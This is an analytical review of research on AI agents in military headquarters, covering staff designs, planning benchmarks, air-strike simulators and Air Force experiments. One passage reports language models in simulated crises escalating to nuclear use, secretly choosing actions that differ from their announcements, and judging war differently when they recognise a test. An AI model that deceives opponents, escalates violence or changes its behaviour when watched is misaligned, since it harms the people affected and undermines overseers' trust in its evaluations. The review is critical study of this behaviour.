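The study's main finding is that the Adaptive Staff scored highest across all models and scenarios, and Jensen repeats in Defense One that it beat the alternatives "in each case". The study's appendix contradicts this, since the Relational Staff scored 0.37 higher in the landing scenario. The Adaptive Staff's overall score also looks wrong. For the other two designs, the overall score equals the average of the three scenario scores, but the Adaptive Staff's scenario scores average 4.23, not 4.39. If 4.23 is right, its lead over the Relational Staff falls from 0.49 to 0.33.

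A more basic problem is that these scores are the models' opinions. The study did not simulate a battle or time a staff at work. The differences are statistically significant, but this mostly means that the models gave similar answers when asked repeatedly. Asking them another hundred times would make the result more significant without providing any more evidence about war. The prompts may also have favoured the winner, because they used the study's own definition of agentic warfare, in which agents recommend "adaptive courses of action in real time".

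The scoring also excluded the existing staff. Jensen and Strohmeyer write that smaller staffs consistently produced more viable options faster than "larger legacy organizations", but the scores compare only the three new designs.

They call their results illustrative, and the most useful may be those where the Adaptive Staff lost. They suggest that a landing demands close coordination between many kinds of forces, which favours human judgement. They also see a case for the Relational Staff early in a blockade, when a person's restraint can prevent escalation, as it did among Soviet submarine commanders in the Cuban Missile Crisis. If the best design depends on the mission, that is a problem for a brigade that has to cross a river and then defend it two days later.

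They mainly recommend several years of wargames in which rival staff designs face the same threats, with outside evaluators and annual reports to Congress. They want the department to measure its computing power, estimate what agents would need in wartime, and then buy classified systems that still work at the front when the link home fails. Officers would study data analysis and basic statistics, and learn to combine agents and challenge their output. Some mid-grade officers would qualify as "AI facilitators". As a warning, they cite the 1942 fighting off Savo Island, where American sailors did not understand how to use their new radars.

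### Agents as subordinates

Nichols, a cyber officer in the US Air Force, focuses more on who commands the agents than on how the staff is organised. In his view, treating an agent as a subordinate means finding out what it can do, giving it a mission and intent suited to those abilities, and checking how it performs when out of contact.

Nichols doesn't think a single score can show what an agent can do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of tasks that a model has an even chance of completing, measured by the time a human expert would need. By his account, the figure was four minutes in 2023 and had passed 16 hours by August 2026. But results vary from task to task. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved a 30-hour robotics task six times out of six, then twice failed a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. Nichols would therefore certify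 agents task by task, much as armies certify soldiers, and have technical officers retest a model whenever a commander retrains it.

A certified agent would receive the commander's intent along with limits such as when to abort. It would have to keep working when communications fail, so Nichols wants units to hold their own models rather than depend on a company's servers. The enemy can cut the connection to those servers, and a domestic dispute can also end access. For the latter, Nichols cites the 2026 order for federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models.

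Responsibility does not pass to the agent along with the task. A soldier who fails can be retrained, dismissed or punished, but an agent has no career to lose and, in law, no guilty mind. Nichols assigns the agent's share of responsibility to the commander who fielded it. Agents also pose a different risk from that of a single soldier failing, because many agents may run on the same model and fail in the same way at once.

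Nichols proposes a trial that would give about six officers an agentic unit each for a year. Each unit would have real missions and ten people: a commander, a deputy, a mission commander, a technical certifying officer, a lawyer and five noncommissioned officers. Agents would do everything else, so no person would serve as executive officer, intelligence officer or fires planner. The trials would start with intelligence and cyber operations and would not include lethal force, so they would provide little evidence about the fires planner's job. Each unit would keep its orders, model versions and records of human intervention, and would count the taskings that no human wrote.

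Certifying agents on tasks is in tension with giving them intent, because certification covers only listed tasks, while commander's intent is for situations nobody listed, such as when the bridge is gone and the brigade is out of contact. A human officer's good performance on the listed tasks is reasonable evidence of good sense elsewhere, but the failure on a ten-second task suggests that this inference is much weaker for an agent. Nichols's evidence that agents can follow intent comes from his hobby project, which he says only he audits. Counting the taskings that no human wrote would still be worthwhile in any headquarters that uses agents.

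### The mission-command objection

Wilcox and Metcalf, who teach at the US Army War College, cite the CSIS study and reject its premise. They start from Army doctrine's distinction between the art of command, which is the exercise of authority through judgement and leadership, and the science of control, which is the procedures and information systems that support it. They accept AI in the science of control, but they argue that command means directing violence and being responsible for the lives of the people who carry it out. In their view, it relies on experience, intuition and a bond with the troops, through which a good commander knows their morale and what they can do.

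On this view, replacing the staff's thinking with agents would weaken mission command. According to War on the Rocks, the US Army's version requires competence, mutual trust, shared understanding and a willingness to accept risk, among other things. A brigade commander can let a battalion abandon the plan because the two commanders have trained together and share an understanding of its purpose. Wilcox and Metcalf ask what happens when a subordinate's initiative effectively replaces the goal of the operation, or can only work if someone takes forces from a neighbouring unit. A written statement of intent is unlikely to settle such cases in advance, so settling them takes people who trust one another and will answer for the result.

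The objection applies to staff officers as well as commanders. A good staff officer "owns" a problem, in Wilcox and Metcalf's phrase, because the officer has to brief the plan and soldiers have to carry it out. If agents do the thinking, the staff will present a plan it does not understand to a commander who cannot question it properly. The headquarters will then act faster than anyone in it can follow, and may use force in ways that no longer serve the political purpose of the war. Jensen and Strohmeyer partly concede the point, citing the adage that plans are worthless but planning is priceless and admitting that agents put the value of planning at risk.

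Wilcox and Metcalf also argue that language models cannot do the work. Their evidence comes mainly from Army War College wargames. The 2025 games they describe used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so their claims about its limits need checking against newer models.

They write that language models lack "valid and reliable computational ability". This is a fair criticism of a model that predicts the digits of a sum one after another, but an agent can run ordinary code to calculate the sum.

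Another claim, that models have no reliable memory beyond the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once), is largely out of date as a general limit. Agents can now keep notes and search files outside that window, and a model with an even chance of finishing work that takes an expert 16 hours must be able to build on its earlier steps. Agents still lose caveats when they hand work to each other, as the previous section showed.

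The claim about geospatial reasoning is harder to judge. An agent can use mapping software to find which slopes a tank can climb or how long a road march takes, and the robotics result may show some grasp of physical space. But neither tests whether a model can look at a riverbank and see how an enemy would use it. The objection is weaker than it was, but neither Nichols nor the CSIS study refutes it.

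Wilcox and Metcalf's boldest claim is that the design of models prevents them from ever reasoning abductively. Abduction usually means inferring the best explanation for the evidence, but they use it for reasoning about problems without precedent. Their main example is an exercise in which the model, like the students, failed to bring up Taiwan. Newer models make the general claim hard to defend. Nichols reports that Mythos Preview excelled at writing software exploits that would take a well-paid expert a working day. He adds that the 2026 winner of the leading abstract-reasoning benchmark used a model that he runs at home. Such tests use unfamiliar puzzles to keep models from relying on memory.

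Wilcox and Metcalf are more convincing when they predict that a model will fail unpredictably in a new situation. For example, a commander would not expect a model that had solved a 30-hour task to fail a ten-second one. But people also fail when surprised, and Wilcox and Metcalf don't compare how often models and people do so.

Most of Wilcox and Metcalf's claims about reasoning are therefore out of date, but their argument about ownership does not depend on them. They write that the technology will evolve while the "cognitive and moral dilemmas persist", and they defended the same position on the college's War Room (2026) podcast. Better models could even make the problem worse. Denzel (2026), in *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not*, argues that AI produces plausible plans that hide the places where somebody needs to make a judgement. A tired major who would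 probably notice an obvious gap in a plan may simply sign a polished one. This is a good reason for officers to do enough of the planning to understand it, but it does not show that a headquarters needs as many officers as it has now.

### Smaller headquarters or tighter control

*The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) proposes a more limited reorganisation, which would shrink the part of a headquarters that produces information and largely keep the part that coordinates it and is accountable for it. The reorganisation would start with the running estimate, each section's constantly updated assessment of its own area. If an agent keeps the fuel figures and enemy positions up to date overnight, fewer people have to. A smaller staff needs fewer vehicles and radios, so it can spread out more easily.

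The same cuts remove people who could take over in an emergency. If the network fails or a section loses its chief during a crisis, a large staff probably has someone else who knows the job. Richards and Arrington acknowledge this and want the Pentagon to test different designs in one headquarters. The Relational Staff would be especially vulnerable, since losing one switcher could stop the whole process.

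Agents could also move decisions down to lower levels. Defense.info's *Who Really Commands?* (2026), a commentary on a series by Murielle Delaporte, describes assistants that let officers query operational data in ordinary language. A battalion commander at the river could ask where the neighbouring battalion is and how much bridging equipment is left, and act within the brigade commander's intent without waiting for brigade staff.

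The same tools could also centralise control. *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* describes mission command as a deliberate imbalance, with detailed data going up and short statements of intent coming down. Senior headquarters keep orders short partly because they cannot digest all the detail in time to direct everyone. The commander of a division with three brigades, each with four battalions of four companies, can talk to three brigade commanders, but no human staff could read the reports from all 48 companies and write each one a new order every hour. Agents might be able to. A commander who can see that one company has stopped short of a river might then be tempted to order it forward directly.

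The company may have stopped for a reason that is not in the data. If the general keeps stepping in, company commanders will also get used to waiting for orders. An infantry battalion executive officer writing in Small Wars Journal reports that at US combat training centres, units that centralise control act more slowly, make more errors and struggle to recover from them. This is one officer's summary and does not concern AI, but agents would make it easier to centralise control in this way.

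Nichols argues that reliance on distant commercial models pulls the force towards central control, because a unit that loses its link also loses its agents. He also writes that China's military is testing whether AI can replace commanders whom its leader no longer trusts. For an army that does not want subordinates to use their initiative, centralisation would be the main reason to buy agents.

An army could disperse its headquarters among twenty cellars and still centralise decisions, with one general directing every company. This may well happen by default, since the threat of missiles gives staff a reason to spread out, while shared data encourages senior commanders to make more of the decisions themselves. The arrangement would be fragile, because cutting the data link would leave the companies without orders or practice in acting alone. To avoid it, an army would have to decide who may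 use the data and who may give orders through the agents. For example, battalions could query the division's data, but the division's agents would need a battalion's consent to task its drones.

In *Humanity's Last Order*, Lacey (2026) expects that once AI can match people at every cognitive task, it will run the decisive early battles entirely, and any force that keeps humans in or on the loop will lose. Much of his evidence is that AI has already made targeting faster, but a force can find targets faster than its enemy and still choose the wrong ones. Lacey nevertheless wants officers to understand war as deeply as humanly possible, and they have traditionally gained much of that understanding from the staff work that agents would take over.

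### How junior officers learn the work

A captain in an intelligence section learns by drafting and being corrected. If the captain places the enemy's reserve tanks in a marsh, a major questions the placement, and the captain learns not to repeat the mistake, even if the draft itself was useless. If an agent writes the draft, the captain has to check it, which takes the kind of experience that drafting used to provide.

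A headquarters could cut this work for years before noticing any harm, because the majors who check the agents learned the job without them. *Automating the Action Officer* (Canter, 2026) cites research showing that AI's efficiency gains are concentrated among less skilled and less experienced employees. A commander therefore gains most in the short run by giving agents to the officers who most need the practice. Richards and Arrington want more expertise per officer, and Jensen and Strohmeyer want a few "super-empowered" officers, but both plans leave fewer places for people who are not yet experts.

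*AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) also argues that deferring to AI erodes what Clausewitz called *coup d'œil*, the ability to grasp a whole situation quickly, which commanders develop through practice. The Defence Horizon Journal's *Emerging Technologies And The Enduring Principles Of War In European Officer Education* compares unused military skills to the muscles that once moved human ears. Even an enthusiast in The Cipher Brief, who jokes that AI is coming for executive officers' jobs, warns that planning at the click of a button could weaken critical analysis in future generations of leaders. The mechanism is plausible, but none of these sources measures what happens to officers over a career.

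Much staff drafting, such as copying start times from one slide to another, teaches officers very little about tactics. Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, expects staffs to spend less time assembling information and more time interpreting it and judging uncertainty. Jensen likewise expects the time saved on slides and estimates to go into "what if" questions. A lieutenant who fights ten versions of a river crossing against an agent in one afternoon might learn more than one who spends the day formatting an annex. But this only helps if the headquarters uses the saved time for training instead of cutting the lieutenant's post.

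*What Must a Soldier Still Know?* (Reid, 2026) proposes that commanders draw a "competence line" that separates tasks for machines, tasks that people and machines share, and skills that soldiers must be able to use without machine help. Commanders would then train and test people accordingly. A brigade might let an agent format the collection matrix but still require the intelligence officer to template an enemy force by hand. The fires planner might have to use a map and range tables to work out which guns can reach the far bank of a river, and the executive officer might have to run a day of planning with the network switched off.

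Canter's simpler rule is that officers should frame a problem themselves before they turn to AI. The captain, for example, could sketch the enemy's likely plan on one page before opening the agent's version, then spend half an hour discussing the differences with the major. This might add an hour to each plan, but it would give the major something independent to compare with the agent's work.

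## Benchmarks and simulations of AI planners

Whether a headquarters can leave drafting to AI agents depends on the quality of the drafts, which several groups have tried to measure without a real staff. A benchmark gives every model the same tasks and scores the answers by fixed rules. A simulation carries out an AI's decisions in a computer model of a battle or crisis. Researchers can run either hundreds of times, which would be impossible with a real brigade, but the results depend heavily on what the rules reward.

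*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026), the test closest to ordinary staff work, gave twenty language models the paperwork for ten invented crises and asked for a mission analysis brief on each. Three of its four authors work for Scale AI and the fourth for the company Data Machines.

### How MA-Bench grades a brief

Each crisis has a packet of ten to twelve documents, including the initiating order, intelligence summaries, lists of forces, legal annexes and the commander's first guidance. The longest packet is about 243,000 characters. In one crisis, Gulf Guardian, the United States declares a no-fly zone over the Cuban coast to protect civilians after Russia and China veto a United Nations resolution. The staff must also prepare plans for a landing and for regime change, which nobody has yet authorised. The packets deliberately include some unconfirmed reports and conflicting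 figures, and briefs that point these out earn marks.

Planning experts wrote 1,257 pass/fail items for the ten crises. Of these, 1,100 are requirements that a sound brief should meet, and 157 are specific wrong moves. Some requirements repeat a fact from a single document, and others combine several facts. The hardest requirements involve a judgement that appears in no document, such as seeing that open preparation for regime change would undermine the case for protecting civilians.

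The experts also gave each item a weight. A requirement is worth 9, 5 or 2 points depending on its importance, and a wrong move costs 5 or 9. The score is

S = (Σ wᵢmᵢ − Σ vⱼeⱼ) ÷ Σ wᵢ

where wᵢ is the weight of requirement i, and mᵢ is 1 if the brief meets it and 0 if it doesn't. Likewise, vⱼ is the cost of wrong move j, and eⱼ is 1 if the brief makes it. Suppose an invented brief for the brigade's river crossing faces seven items:

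| Item | Weight | In the brief? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the high ground as the essential objective | 9 | Yes | 9 |
| Asks when the enemy reserve will start to move | 9 | No | 0 |
| States which bank will not bear a tank | 5 | Yes | 5 |
| Gives the hour by which the commander must choose a site | 5 | No | 0 |
| Notes that a civilian ferry is still running | 2 | Yes | 2 |
| Treats the "probable" rocket battery as confirmed | −9 | Yes | −9 |
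| Counts on bridges that belong to another brigade | −5 | No | 0 |

The requirements are worth 30 points in total. The brief earns 16 points and loses 9, so it scores 7 ÷ 30, or 0.23. Without the mistake about the battery, it would have scored 0.53.

The benchmark also reports the unweighted share of items right, which gives higher scores. This brief gets four out of seven, or 57%, because avoiding the last mistake counts as a right answer. A blank page would get two out of seven for the same reason. On the real benchmark, a blank page would get about 12% of the items right and a weighted score of zero.

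### What the briefs left out

The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62% of the items right, met 59% of the requirements, and had a weighted score of 0.57. Grok 4.6 scored 0.54, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.51, and the weakest model, Gemma 4 31B, scored 0.30. With only ten crises, each score has a margin of about ±0.08, so the ranking of the top models is unreliable.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues pooled the results of sixteen models and kept the other four for comparisons within model families. The sixteen met 58% of the requirements that a document stated outright, 49% of those that combined several facts and 33% of those that required judgement. The same pattern held for every model.

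One of Claude Opus 5's briefs on Gulf Guardian shows both kinds of failure. The packet names seven governments that might help, but the brief mentions only "willing regional partners", even though it cites that paragraph three times. Another brief by the same model on the same crisis names all seven. The first brief also never explains how protecting civilians would loosen the Cuban regime's hold, although it has the facts to do so in separate sections, one listing the regime's weaknesses and another calling for publishing evidence of the killings.

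About 60% of the missed requirements were omissions, and under 2% involved wrong or unsupported statements. These shares come from a keyword search of the grader's explanations, which left 28% of the failures unclassified. The test's design also favours this result, because each requirement is for a particular point to appear in the brief, and the usual way to fail is to leave it out. The grader also never sees the packet, so an invented fuel figure doesn't lower the score unless a requirement happens to cover it. Although the benchmark is good evidence that models leave out a lot, it is therefore weak evidence that they rarely make things up.

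The models did best on limits imposed by higher headquarters, where they met 72% of the requirements, and on the higher commander's mission and intent, at 66%. They did worst on the commander's critical information requirements, at 31%, and on decision points and named areas of interest, at 38%. A decision point is the time or place at which the commander must choose, and a named area of interest is a place that somebody must watch to inform that choice. The 38% figure is based on only 29 items, while the 31% figure is based on 133.

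Executive officers and intelligence officers use these products to direct everyone else's attention. At the river, the commander might have to choose between two crossing sites by 02:00, and the right choice might depend on whether the enemy's reserve has left its wood. The intelligence officer needs a drone over the road out of the wood before then, and the executive officer needs to make sure the commander gets the answer in time. If the brief omits the question about the reserve, nobody sends the drone. This omission is harder to catch than a wrong bridge number, which a reviewer can check against the map, because the reviewer has to think of the missing question independently.

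Claude Opus 5 came close on one such item. Its response included a sensible question about whether the aircraft carrier *Nimitz* and its escorts would be available, but no question about whether the plans for a landing were ready. It also did not link either answer to the recommendation the commander would have to make to national leaders.

### How far to trust the scores

A language model, GPT-5.6, graded every brief. To check its grading, four planners with joint military education credentials each graded the same 190 verdicts from ten briefs. The planners often disagreed: their kappa was 0.42, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. They split two against two on 26 verdicts. On the other 164, the model agreed with the majority 78% of the time. Adding the model to the panel as a fifth grader lowered kappa only slightly, to 0.41.

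The judge model therefore grades about as consistently as a planner, though planners are not very consistent on this task. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues chose the judge and its instructions using this sample, so the judge's measured consistency is probably slightly too high. A second judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was somewhat more lenient but ranked the models in nearly the same order.

The grades for wrong moves are much less reliable. The production judge found an average of three to five wrong moves per brief, depending on the model, of which about two were critical. But when human planners and the judging model both checked a sample for critical wrong moves, the planners' majority found the mistake in about 9% of cases and the judging model in about 45%. Confusing wording may explain part of the gap, since a "pass" on these items means that the brief made the mistake, and the makers later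 corrected thirteen items that were worded the other way round. The three-to-five figure is best treated as a rough estimate until someone repeats the check with the corrected items.

The length limit also affects the ranking. The prompt set a limit of 3,000 words, and the software cut off anything beyond that before grading. It cut 27 of Claude Opus 5's 30 briefs and none of GPT-6 Astra's. Without the limit, scores rose by about 0.10 on average, and Claude Opus 5 moved from third place to first with a score of 0.70. The limit is reasonable because commanders want short briefs, but some of the missing content was material that the models had found and failed to fit in. Briefs that never reached the limit were still weak on information requirements and decision points.

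The provider's content filter cut off all five of Claude Fable 5.1's briefs on one crisis and four of five on another, mid-sentence and without explanation. Excluding those nine briefs raises the model's score from 0.43 to 0.51. In a headquarters, cutoffs like these on two of ten crises would be a serious defect, however good the other briefs were.

The benchmark has no human-written briefs for comparison, because each would take a planning team a week or more. Nobody therefore knows whether a score of 62% is far below what a competent staff would get or close to it. A human brief would lose marks too, because the items give no partial credit and experts disagree about what satisfies them.

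Each model also worked from a single prompt containing the whole packet. An agent system could search the packet again for missing facts, count its own words, and use a second agent solely to check what the commander still needs to know. This would probably recover many of the stated facts, but is less certain to supply the missing judgements, since telling five of the models to reason for longer changed their scores by at most 0.08, and not always upwards.

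Scale AI has a commercial interest in the subject. Besides the Donovan platform, it built Defense Llama, which *Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025) describes as a language model trained on military doctrine and the law of war to answer defence questions. A finding that general-purpose models fall short could help the company sell specialised ones. However, it has published the packets, items, briefs and individual verdicts, so readers can check the grading. Future models may also train on the published answers.

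Anthropic and OpenAI have since released successors to the models tested. GPT-6 Astra beat the older GPT-5.4 by 0.115, so the newest models would probably score higher than 62%.

### Flying the plan in a simulator

MA-Bench grades a document without testing what would happen if a unit acted on it. *IFPV*, from Zhengzhou University in China, plans an air strike and then runs it against simulated defences. A Pathfinder agent proposes routes, an Analyst estimates each route's time, losses and chance of success, and a Planner chooses among them and schedules the bombers and fighters. A rule-based Validator checks limits such as ammunition and timing and sends violations back to the Planner to fix.

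The defending side used a small language model, trained on simulated flights, to predict where aircraft would go next. The researchers weighted the training towards bombers so that the defence would concentrate on the aircraft that mattered most and be harder to fool with decoys.

Against a weaker defence without the predictive model, the full team of agents succeeded in 86% of runs, compared with 72% for a single model that wrote the plan in one step. Average aircraft losses fell from 2.28 to 1.33. The paper's abstract reports these gains as relative changes of 19.4% and 41.7%. Against the predictive defence, the team succeeded in 61% of runs, compared with 49% for plans from Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3% for those from Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

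Adding agents did not by itself improve results. Without the Pathfinder, the team succeeded in 65% of runs, worse than the single model. Without the Planner, it succeeded in 73%, about the same as the single model. This suggests that a military staff can lose the benefit of dividing up the work if a specialist is missing.

According to the verifier paper's abstract, the predictive defence stopped 31.8% more plans than a traditional rule-based one, but this figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's published results. Averaged across four plan generators and two difficulty levels, the share of plans stopped rises from about 66% to 71.5%, a relative increase of 8%. Oddly, Gemini's and DeepSeek's plans also did better in the "difficult" setting than in the "easy" one.

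In a smaller comparison, human experts and a language model each ranked seven plans by reading them, and the simulator then ranked the same plans by simulating the flights. The experts' ranking differed from the simulator's only in the order of the top two plans. The language model misjudged more plans and ranked one that suffered heavy losses fourth. *IFPV* cites this result in support of simulation, but it also supports having an experienced officer read the plan.

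The simulated battle takes place on a flat map and lasts at most twenty seconds. The attackers follow their timetable whatever happens, and the planner starts with the position, condition and ammunition of every unit on both sides, so, as with COA-GPT, the task includes no work for an intelligence officer. A fires planner would recognise the task of suppressing air defences just long enough for a bomber to get through. The results provide little evidence about a strike that takes hours to prepare, against defences that nobody has fully located.

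### China's virtual commander

Some Chinese researchers have automated the commander as well, though only inside a simulator. Armed forces test joint operational plans in simulations, but Jia, Ming and Ge (2025) write in *Virtual commander's operational decision-making model based on thinking simulation* that the simulated headquarters cannot make intelligent decisions, so people have to make them, which limits the number of runs. EurAsian Times' *China Unveils World's 1st Virtual Military Commander* adds that too few human commanders are available for the work. An artificial commander would let the simulation run repeatedly without people making the decisions.

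Chen's South China Morning Post report, *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander*, describes an AI commander confined to a laboratory at the National Defence University's Joint Operations College in Shijiazhuang. It imitates a human commander's experience, habits of thought and personality, including the flaws. Casawi's *World's First AI Military Commander Developed and Confined in a Chinese Lab*, which closely follows Chen's report, adds that the designers limited its memory to imitate human forgetting. The virtual commander makes decisions, but its orders move only simulated forces. Chen reports that people keep authority over real headquarters, under the principle that the Communist Party commands the gun.

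This aim is very different from that of a staff agent. An experimenter testing how a plan would fare under a typical general may want a virtual commander that forgets the second bridge, which would be a fault in an intelligence agent serving the brigade at the river. A convincing imitation would make the virtual commander useful for testing plans, but it wouldn't show that it commands well.

The title and stated purpose of Jia and colleagues' paper support the main claim about the virtual commander, but the more colourful details depend on the South China Morning Post's reporting and should be treated with some care. Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* disputes an earlier story in the newspaper about links between a Chinese military laboratory and commercial language models. That story was based on a paper in the same journal as Jia and colleagues'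 paper.

Official Chinese writing also gives little support to the idea that this laboratory work is a step towards replacing generals. According to a count in War on the Rocks, the number of articles in a Chinese military newspaper explicitly asserting the human commander's final authority over AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Much of this increase reflects the paper's growing coverage of AI, but the share of its AI articles that made this assertion also rose, from 4.7% to 6.1%. The increase could mean that the principle is secure or that people have begun to doubt it.

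A more recent Chinese system assists human commanders instead. The Defense Post's *China Says AI Outperformed Human Commanders With 90% Accuracy in Simulation* reports that the system made decisions 43% faster than experienced commanders in simulated amphibious assaults. The 90% in the headline is its accuracy in identifying relevant information, so neither figure measures the quality of its decisions.

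### Language models as heads of state

The best-known simulations concern national leaders, and many end badly. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had five language models make military and foreign-policy decisions for invented countries. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that all five escalated at first and that most occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions, though peaceful actions were more common. A 2025 study found similar behavior in twelve newer models. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) found that rewording or rerunning a prompt could change a model's decision.

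In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set three newer models against one another in 21 simulated nuclear crises. Each turn, the two leaders assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Their options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. There was also a small chance that a random accident would replace a chosen action with a more extreme one, and only the side that suffered the accident would know.

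Claude Sonnet 4 crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use in 86% of its games, Gemini 3 Flash in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. These figures count every action at or above that level of the escalation ladder, including some threats of larger strikes, so they may overstate actual use. All-out war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases the accident rule moved GPT-5.2's already extreme choices to the top of the ladder.

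Eight of the options were concessions, and no model chose one. The mildest action any model took was returning to the starting position, which made up about 7% of choices. GPT-5.2 was cautious and lost every game without a deadline, but when there was one, it won 75% of its games and crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in all of them. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain some of this change.

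*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tests the advice that models give rather than how they play a game. Eight models recommended actions for named countries in 151 scenarios and their variations, answering each version five times. In the crisis scenarios, they could recommend not escalating, or threatening or using conventional or nuclear force. The benchmark comes from CSIS and Scale AI. It shares one author with MA-Bench, and Jensen is also an author of the CSIS staff designs.

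Nuclear use made up less than 2% of every model's answers in these crises, while nuclear threats ranged from 8% to 22%. Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of that difference may reflect real doctrine, but the benchmark has no expert answers to judge it against.

The two 2026 studies give very different impressions of nuclear use, even though both tested GPT-5.2. Part of the difference comes from the length of Payne's games, which averaged about 16 turns. A 2% chance on each turn would add up to 28% over a game if the turns were independent, which is still well short of 64%. The rest probably comes from the setting. Payne's models played a game with a winner, against a rival that could deceive them and whose betrayals they remembered, while *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* asked a single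 question and offered a list of answers. A model may also recognise that it is being tested, and *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) reports that this changes its judgements about war.

### From a head of state to a brigade staff

These simulated crises do not show that a brigade's fires agent will be reckless. A simulated president chooses whether to start or widen a war, whereas the brigade at the river is already fighting one, with orders, restrictions on targets and no nuclear weapons. Recommending artillery fire on a confirmed rocket battery is more forceful than waiting, but it may be the right choice. Jensen and colleagues also found that a model's behaviour in one area of nuclear policy did not predict its behaviour in another. Claude, for example, was among the least forceful models in crises but refused to cooperate on arms control more often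 than most. If a model's tendencies in crises do not carry over to arms control, there is little reason to assume that they carry over to planning artillery fire.

Park and colleagues cite simulations of opposing national leaders as a sign that language models could play an important part in automated military decision support. The simulations show that a model can follow a long contest and reason about an opponent. They are weak evidence for command post work, however, because they do not test whether a model can read a division order or notice that a bridge is too weak for a tank.

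The findings are more useful as a list of things to test in a staff agent, and inconsistency is the clearest of these. In the nuclear crises, all five runs of the same prompt gave the same answer only 43% of the time, and in 24% of cases a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A fires officer normally sees one run, so if the agent recommends striking the wood beyond the river, the officer can't tell whether a second run would have recommended another drone pass instead.

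Evaluations should test the effect of deadlines, because a brigade always has them. An evaluator could give the agent the same unconfirmed target ten hours before the crossing and two hours before it, and check whether the agent recommends firing without confirmation only when time is short. The shorter deadline may justify more urgency, but it would not justify a weaker standard of evidence.

The unused concessions are a reason to check whether an agent ever proposes to delay the crossing, give up a site or pull a company back. These are ordinary military options, but a staff that sees only different ways to attack may not notice their absence. The wording of the task could also lead an agent to omit them. When Jensen and colleagues let models reject the listed answers on a sample of arms-control questions, 14 of 24 responses did so, and all 14 proposed conditional cooperation, which was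 not on the original list.

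## The US Air Force experiments comparing AI tools with human planners

Since April 2025, the US Air Force has held a series of two-week events in Las Vegas where air battle managers and AI tools work on the same kinds of problem. These events offer a more direct comparison than simulated battles, which leave out the crew that would use the tools. Four of them are called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Another, in May 2026, linked several tools together and added "Multi-" to the name, making it MASH. The results are mainly relevant to the fires planner, whose work is closest to a battle manager's.

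The Air Force's Advanced Battle Management System Cross-Functional Team leads the series and announces many of the results. Each event tests tools for one or more of the 13 battle-management decisions in the team's Transformational Model. The Air Force wants to use the findings to write requirements for software it will buy, so the organisers had an interest in the tools doing well. The figures come from press releases and interviews, which don't give the scoring rules or the number of plans scored.

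### DASH 1 and the seven-fold speed-up

DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series* describes how the experiments run. Battle managers first work through a scenario with the tools they use at their home bases, while programmers watch. The programmers then write software for the decision under study, try it in similar scenarios and take corrections from the battle managers. Lieutenant Colonel Wesley Schultz, then director of operations at the host squadron, said the experiments differ from a test, where "people go in expecting to pass".

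The experiments are a sensible way to find out what software to buy. But they have a weakness as a measurement, because the programmers tune each tool on scenarios much like the final one, with help from the people who will try it.

DASH 1, held in April 2025, dealt with Perceive Actionable Entity, the task of deciding what to do about something on the battlefield, such as attacking, rescuing or resupplying it. Four companies and a team of military programmers built tools, and American and Canadian battle managers used them. Henley (2025) reports the initial results in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*. Crews with the tools made decisions in a seventh of the time taken by crews without them. The software also responded to more than twice as many problems as the people had alone and produced three times as many valid solutions, with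 errors "on par with human error".

The crews always worked without the tools first. According to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*, the second scenario was similar to the first but not identical. By the time they used the tools, the battle managers had practised once and had spent days explaining their work to programmers, which could also have improved their performance. Practice alone is unlikely to explain a sevenfold increase in speed, but the published results don't separate its effect from the software's.

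### DASH 2 and "400 times faster"

The second event, in July 2025, covered the next decision, matching a weapon to a target, which is harder than choosing a bomb. In *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, Captain Steven Mohan, one of the battle managers, told DefenseScoop that one strike might need weapons on two aircraft, a third aircraft gathering intelligence and a data link between them.

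Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team, gave reporters the best-known figures in September. He said the software took roughly eight seconds to produce ten courses of action, while the human crew took 16 minutes to produce three (The War Zone, *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*). The software therefore finished its batch about 120 times faster. Per course of action, the crew took 320 seconds and the software took about 0.8, a ratio of about 400. *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (Breaking Defense, 2025) sets out this second calculation, which is probably where "400 times faster" comes from.

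The official figures also differ. In *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, Henley reports that the tools made recommendations in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as people did. Ten plans against three is only about three times as many. Colonel John Ohlund, the team's director, told DefenseScoop that the machines were sixteen times faster. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. These numbers can't all describe the same comparison, and the Air Force has not explained how they relate.

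A crew carries out only one plan, so the per-plan figure counts nine that nobody will use, and it includes plans that would fail. Claude said that some of the software's plans were not viable and gave the example of an infrared-guided weapon chosen for cloudy weather, when cloud can hide the target's heat from the weapon's sensor. Breaking Defense pointed out that subtle mistakes like this are harder to catch than absurd ones and take more expertise to correct.

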